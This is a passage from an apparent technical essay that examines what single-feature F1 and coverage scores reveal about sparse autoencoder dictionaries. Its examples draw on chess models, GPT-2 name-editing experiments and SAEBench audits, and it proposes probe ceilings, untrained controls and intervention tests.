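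Agreement between runs can also be misleading. *Archetypal* SAEs restrict feature directions to mixtures of representative data points, and seemed to produce far more consistent dictionaries. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this consistency to a shared starting point and to the way researchers measured it. Runs that start from the same place may agree without having found anything in the model. *Aligned Training* (2026) is more promising. It changes how the encoder and decoder relate to each other and reports better agreement across seeds on Gemma-2-2B. But runs with the same training objective can also share its biases, such as a tendency to merge concepts that often occur together.

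The same method would be useful in chess. The coverage of 0.90 for en passant shows only that at least one dictionary has such a feature. Training many SAEs with different seeds and counting how often the feature appears would show whether training on this model produces it regularly or only by chance, but we know of no such count.

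## What does a single-feature score show?

Coverage in chess, one-to-one matching in vision models and k-sparse probing with *k* = 1 all grade a dictionary by its best single feature for each concept. Researchers tend to treat a low score as a fault in the dictionary. That reading depends on three premises:

1. The model represents the concept.
2. A good dictionary has one feature for each concept that the model represents.
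3. If a dictionary has such a feature, that feature gets a high F1 score.

If all three premises are true, a low score does mean the dictionary is poor, so anyone who objects has to reject one of them. Treating a high score as a success also assumes that only a feature for the concept could score well. The check features that stopped activating when Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the plus sign are a counterexample.

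### Does the model represent the concept?

The usual evidence is a linear probe. A standard SAE feature can hardly outperform one, since both are weighted sums with a cut-off. In the chess model, Karvonen and colleagues' probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 entries, including pins, forks and captures of the queen. Coverage still compares every concept with a perfect score of 1. For pins, the best feature scores 0.33 and the probe scores 0.67, so about half of the gap between the feature's score and 1 is not due to the SAE.

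A stricter standard comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used labels to build a dictionary by hand, checked that it worked, and then compared SAEs with it. Their test case was GPT-2 Small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the answer name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The direction for an attribute with value *v* is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

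$$\mathbf{u}_{v} = \operatorname{mean}\big(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{attribute} = v\big) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{x})$$

With enough data, this direction shrinks to zero for any attribute that a linear probe cannot detect, so the method doesn't produce directions for absent concepts. Averaging works because the three attributes vary independently. Makelov and colleagues recommend regression for correlated attributes, and most chess concepts are correlated.

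Three active features per activation vector were enough for a good reconstruction. The team subtracted one direction and added another to change the answer name from Mary to Anna. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when the team inserted activations from a sentence that contained Anna. This is better evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the model uses the attribute as well as containing it.

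The SAEs did less well than the hand-built dictionary. Those trained only on sentences of this kind could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer name, but they needed more changes to do so. With SAEs trained on general web text, 32 or more features often had to be changed to have a noticeable effect. Karvonen and colleagues object that the method doesn't scale because it requires a detailed understanding of the model's computation. GPT-2's computation on these sentences was already among the best studied in any language model, and nobody has an equally detailed account of how the chess model handles pins.

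### Does a good dictionary need one feature per concept?

Makelov and colleagues also describe several dictionaries that could represent the same names in different ways. The table adds the best F1 that each would achieve for a single answer name. We calculated these scores ourselves, assuming that all 216 names in the dataset are equally common.

| How the dictionary represents the answer name | Best F1 for one name | Features to replace to change the name |
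|---|---|---|
| One feature for each name | 1.00 | One |
| A gender feature plus a correction for each name | 1.00 | One or two |
| Overlapping pairs of names, with each name in two pairs | 0.67 | Up to two |
| One feature for each combination of both names and their order | 0.005 | All of them |

In the third dictionary, "Mary" might belong to the pairs Mary–Anna and Mary–John. Each pair feature is active for every "Mary", but only half of its activations are for "Mary", so its F1 is 0.67. Together, the two features identify "Mary" exactly, and a researcher can use them to edit the name. The last dictionary has 430 features for sentences with the answer "Mary", each covering one in 430 of those sentences. Changing the name means replacing the entire description of the sentence. Both usable and useless dictionaries can therefore have low single-feature scores.

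Makelov and colleagues report that their SAEs resembled the dictionary of overlapping groups more than any of the others. One feature they illustrate responds to 23 names. It would have an F1 of about 0.08 as a detector of any one of those names, but could score close to 1 as a detector of the whole group.

A low single-feature score can also result from the choice of concept. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that some human concepts are combinations of the model's own units, even if many are not. For instance, the model might represent "the letter L" as "capital L" OR "lower-case l". He therefore built artificial test concepts by joining known directions with AND and OR. A dictionary that recovered every true direction would still get a low single-feature score on many of those concepts.

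But a low score sometimes reflects a real fault in the SAE. Makelov and colleagues found that one component of GPT-2 contained both the answer name and the repeated name, and that removing either affected the output. They trained SAEs on that component with many settings. Most settings produced a feature with an F1 above 0.5 for nearly every answer name, but none produced such features for more than 22 repeated names. The hand-built dictionary had a direction for each repeated name, so the model did represent them and the SAEs missed them.

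The order of the names is harder to judge. SAEs split this two-valued attribute among ten or more features with no clear meaning, though some of these features recurred across different random seeds and training data. Makelov and colleagues accept that the attribute may not be part of the most economical description of the activations.

### Three ways to get a middling score

The premise that F1 detects a concept's feature fails whenever different situations produce the same number. The calculations in this part are our own. If a feature is never wrong but finds only a share *r* of the cases, its precision is 1 and its recall is *r*, so

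$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

F1 treats precision and recall alike, so a feature with perfect recall and precision *r* gets the same score as one with perfect precision and recall *r*.

If *m* perfectly precise features each cover an equal share of the cases, then *r* = 1/*m* and the best single-feature score is 2/(*m* + 1), which is 0.67 for two features and 0.33 for five. This formula requires an even split because the best score depends on the largest share, not on the number of features. If one of the five features covers half the cases, the best score is 0.67 again.

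A feature can score well despite absorption, in which more specific features fire in place of a general one. If this happens in 30 per cent of the general feature's cases, and the feature makes no other mistakes, its recall is 0.7 and its score is 0.82. Most people would call that a good feature, although the cases it misses are all of a few particular kinds.

A feature that is always on gets an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for a concept with frequency *p*. At *p* = 0.35 that is 0.52, which is higher than the score of a feature that fires on one in three of the concept's cases and has no false positives.

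### What the pin score could mean

The best pin feature in the chess SAEs has an F1 of 0.33. It could be one of five precise features that each detect a different fifth of the pins. It could be a broad feature that is on for every pin but right only a fifth of the time, such as one that detects only one of two conditions needed for a pin, or even a feature that is always on, if pins occur in 20 per cent of positions. It could also be a mediocre detector whose precision and recall are both 0.33.

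Other scores rule out some of these explanations. Five precise features would together find every pin, so board reconstruction would score near 1, but it scores only 0.20. The always-on explanation also looks wrong. The best feature from the random network scores 0.25 on pins. If that network's SAEs include a feature that is nearly always on, which would explain their 0.52 for "the player could give check", then an always-on feature can score at most 0.25 on pins, and pins occur in at most 14 per cent of positions. The best feature could still be a mediocre one, or a broad one that identifies pins only in combination with another feature. No published score distinguishes these two explanations.

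The best score for "the player could give check" is 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the random network, so only 0.02 can be attributed to anything the trained network has learned. Without that comparison, 0.54 might suggest a concept divided among two or three features.

### Choosing the best of thousands

The best score among many candidates tends to be high even if none of them detects the concept. Suppose that a concept is present in 20 of 1,000 positions, and that each of 81,920 detectors (8,192 features at ten thresholds) is on in 20 positions chosen at random. The average detector will match less than one of the 20 cases, but the best will probably match five and score 0.25. With 30,000 positions and 600 cases, the best would score only about 0.05, because chance affects scores less in a larger sample. This is again our own calculation, and it treats the detectors as independent, although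 those that use the same feature at different thresholds are not.

A feature is therefore unlikely to score well by pure luck in chess, where a program can label any number of positions. Luck matters more for rare bird attributes, which people have to label by hand. This is why *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* subtracts an untrained SAE's score. Scoring on held-out examples would also help, but Karvonen and colleagues describe separate sets of 1,000 games for board reconstruction and not for coverage.

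In chess, a larger worry is that a detector follows a related cue, such as the move number, and searching more candidates makes finding such a detector more likely. The published chess scores also take the best result from a collection of SAEs. If that collection includes all 500 or more SAEs, the search covered at least 20 million detectors for each concept. A control corrects for this only if the researchers searched as many SAEs for the random network.

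### Thresholds and lists of concepts

Some features are weakly active on nearly everything and strongly active on one concept. Such a feature is almost always on if the threshold is zero, but it may detect the concept perfectly if the threshold is 10 per cent of its maximum activation. Makelov and colleagues use a threshold of zero and list the fact that F1 ignores activation strength among its limitations. Klotz and colleagues also use zero in the vision study, but they do so on purpose, because they consider a feature poorly separated if people have to check its strength to know which concept it stands for.

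The chess evaluation tests each feature at ten thresholds, which removes most of this problem but adds a smaller one. Each threshold is a fraction of the feature's largest recorded activation. If one unusual position activates a feature twelve times as strongly as normal, the feature's normal activations are about 8 per cent of the maximum, and every threshold except zero counts them as off.

The list of concepts matters at least as much. Karvonen and colleagues say that their metrics are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions and that their list may leave out important strategic ideas. The wording of a concept alone can change a result. For example, the SAE feature for pins that block a diagonal check scores poorly on "there is a pin on the board", but it would have raised the average if the list had included the narrower concept.

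The average also doesn't show how the list is weighted. If every concept counts once, as in the coverage formula, threatened squares and legal destination squares make up 128 of the 140 strategic concepts. Losing the en passant feature completely would lower a dictionary's average by about 0.006. The individual scores are therefore more informative than the average about abstract concepts.

### Do the scores separate good dictionaries from bad ones?

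Two critiques from 2026 directly test benchmark scores. Chanin audited six of the tests in *SAEBench*, starting with repeatability. He ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is reliable.

| Probing test | Average accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
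| Original, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Original, 5 datasets, five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Newer version, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Newer version, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |

The original one-feature test gives noisy scores, but the newer version shows that single-feature scores need not be noisy. The newer version uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses the strength of the probe's penalty by cross-validation.

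Chanin then trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. On the original one-feature test, a different variant scored best for each seed. Rankings by one feature and by ten features were negatively correlated, at −0.4, so a researcher could reverse the order of similar dictionaries by changing *k*, the number of features used. The newer test did find a small real difference between the variants, both with one feature and with five. The metrics agreed moderately well when the SAEs were very different. Single-feature accuracy can therefore reveal large differences between dictionaries, but detecting small improvements requires many datasets and several training runs.

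The audit also weakens some earlier evidence from removing concepts. SAEs with large dictionaries scored worse on the *SAEBench* test that removes gender from a classifier of professors and nurses, as splitting and absorption would predict. But Chanin found that when the test removes 500 features, its score falls as an SAE trains, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. On artificial data, the score is also negatively correlated with true SAE quality when many features are removed. He recommends against using the test to evaluate SAEs, so the earlier result is weak evidence for either splitting or absorption.

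*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a dictionary has to learn anything to score well, by training SAEs with some parts frozen at random values. One version fixed the feature directions, another kept them close to their random starting points, and a third fixed the encoder weights. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The probing gap is smaller than the difference Chanin considers reliable for single runs of the original one-feature test.

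Other controls are more favourable. In the vision study by Klotz and colleagues, the best single features had a clearly lower average F1 in an untrained SAE than in the trained ones. Two established measures of whether features have a single meaning did not reliably distinguish trained from untrained SAEs, and a third, of how well an SAE preserves the similarities between images, was higher for the untrained SAE. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random directions were much worse at editing names than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, but matched SAEs trained on web text.

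These results are compatible because an SAE with frozen directions is a harder control to beat than an untrained SAE. It can still learn when to switch each feature on. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will respond to almost any common topic. A single-feature score that beats an untrained SAE shows that training helped, but it must also beat the SAE with frozen directions to show that learning the directions helped.

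### The case for single-feature scores

One can defend these scores without assuming anything about how the model works. Finding a concept in a dictionary, watching for it or steering with it is easier if one feature is enough, because a person can read one set of examples and adjust one number. If the concept is spread over five features, they have to know that there are five and find them all. If it is an AND of two, they have to find the right pair among millions. On this view, a score of 0.33 is a bad result even if the model itself divides the concept into five. Makelov and colleagues similarly argue for judging dictionaries by attributes that people chose, because those are the ones people want to understand and control, even if they don't match the model's.

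The defence is good but has two limits. First, F1 weights false alarms and missed cases equally, although users seldom do. Missing most cases is acceptable when collecting examples of a concept, but not when monitoring for dangerous requests. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a feature with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02. Its F1 is only about 0.04, but for a rare concept the feature would be very informative whenever it was active. Reporting precision and recall separately would be more useful for both purposes.

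The other limit is that calculating the score requires labelled examples, and anyone who has those can train a linear probe, which usually detects the concept better. SAEs are mostly useful for concepts that nobody has labelled. For someone using an SAE this way, a coverage score is useful only as an estimate of how often an unlabelled concept will have a single feature that detects it. How good that estimate is depends on how closely the researchers' list resembles the concepts the user will care about, which is another reason to choose the list carefully.

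### How to read a score

Four checks, in order of increasing effort, help to separate the possible explanations of a low score.

A linear probe trained for the concept on the same activations gives an approximate ceiling for the single-feature score. It is approximate because training a probe doesn't maximise F1 directly. If the probe also fails, we can learn little about the dictionary from the feature's low score.

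**Subtract an untrained control.** Run the same search, with as many features and thresholds, where nothing has been learned. The first two checks combine into one number, the share of the distance from control to probe that the best feature covers:

$$\frac{\text{best feature} - \text{control}}{\text{probe} - \text{control}}$$

For the chess scores, this rescaling gives 0.93 for en passant, 0.51 for forks, 0.19 for pins and 0.05 for "the player could give check". Forks and pins had similar raw scores, 0.38 and 0.33, but the best fork feature covers about half of the available distance and the best pin feature less than a fifth. The rescaling is our own, and it has the same weaknesses as the control. For example, check gets a perfect 1.00 because a random network can't expose the plus sign.

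**The change in score as *k*, the number of features in the detector, grows can help show how the SAE represents a concept.** If five precise features share a concept equally, combining them one at a time with OR gives F1 scores of 0.33, 0.57, 0.75, 0.89 and 1.00. If the concept is absorbed, the score starts high and rises a little with each specific feature. If the concept is an AND of two features, OR doesn't improve the score, but it jumps when a k-sparse probe can use both. If the SAE has lost the concept, the score levels off well below that of a probe on the model's activations. Features should be selected and scored on different examples, or the score will rise for any concept. Karvonen's team released its SAEs and code, so this test is possible for pins and checking moves, though we know of no published result.

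The earlier checks all measure correlation, so a feature that detects only a cue that always accompanies the concept can pass them. One kind of intervention tests for this by changing the concept in the input while leaving its usual cues alone, as with the edited bird pictures. For pins, a researcher could compare games that end in positions differing only in whether the king stands behind the attacked piece.

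Another kind of test changes the features and observes the effect on the model. Makelov and colleagues do this without deciding in advance what any feature means. They take two sentences that differ in one attribute and use a search to choose up to *k* features to remove from the first activation vector or add from the second, bringing the first as close as possible to the second. They then compare the model's output after this edit with its output after replacing the whole vector. Because the search can choose different features for each sentence, the test doesn't penalise a dictionary for splitting a concept. In chess, the two inputs could be positions with and without a checking move. Suppose replacing a handful of features changed the model's chance of giving check nearly as much as replacing the whole vector, and replacing an equal number of random features did not. The dictionary would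 then contain the concept in a usable form despite its score of 0.54.
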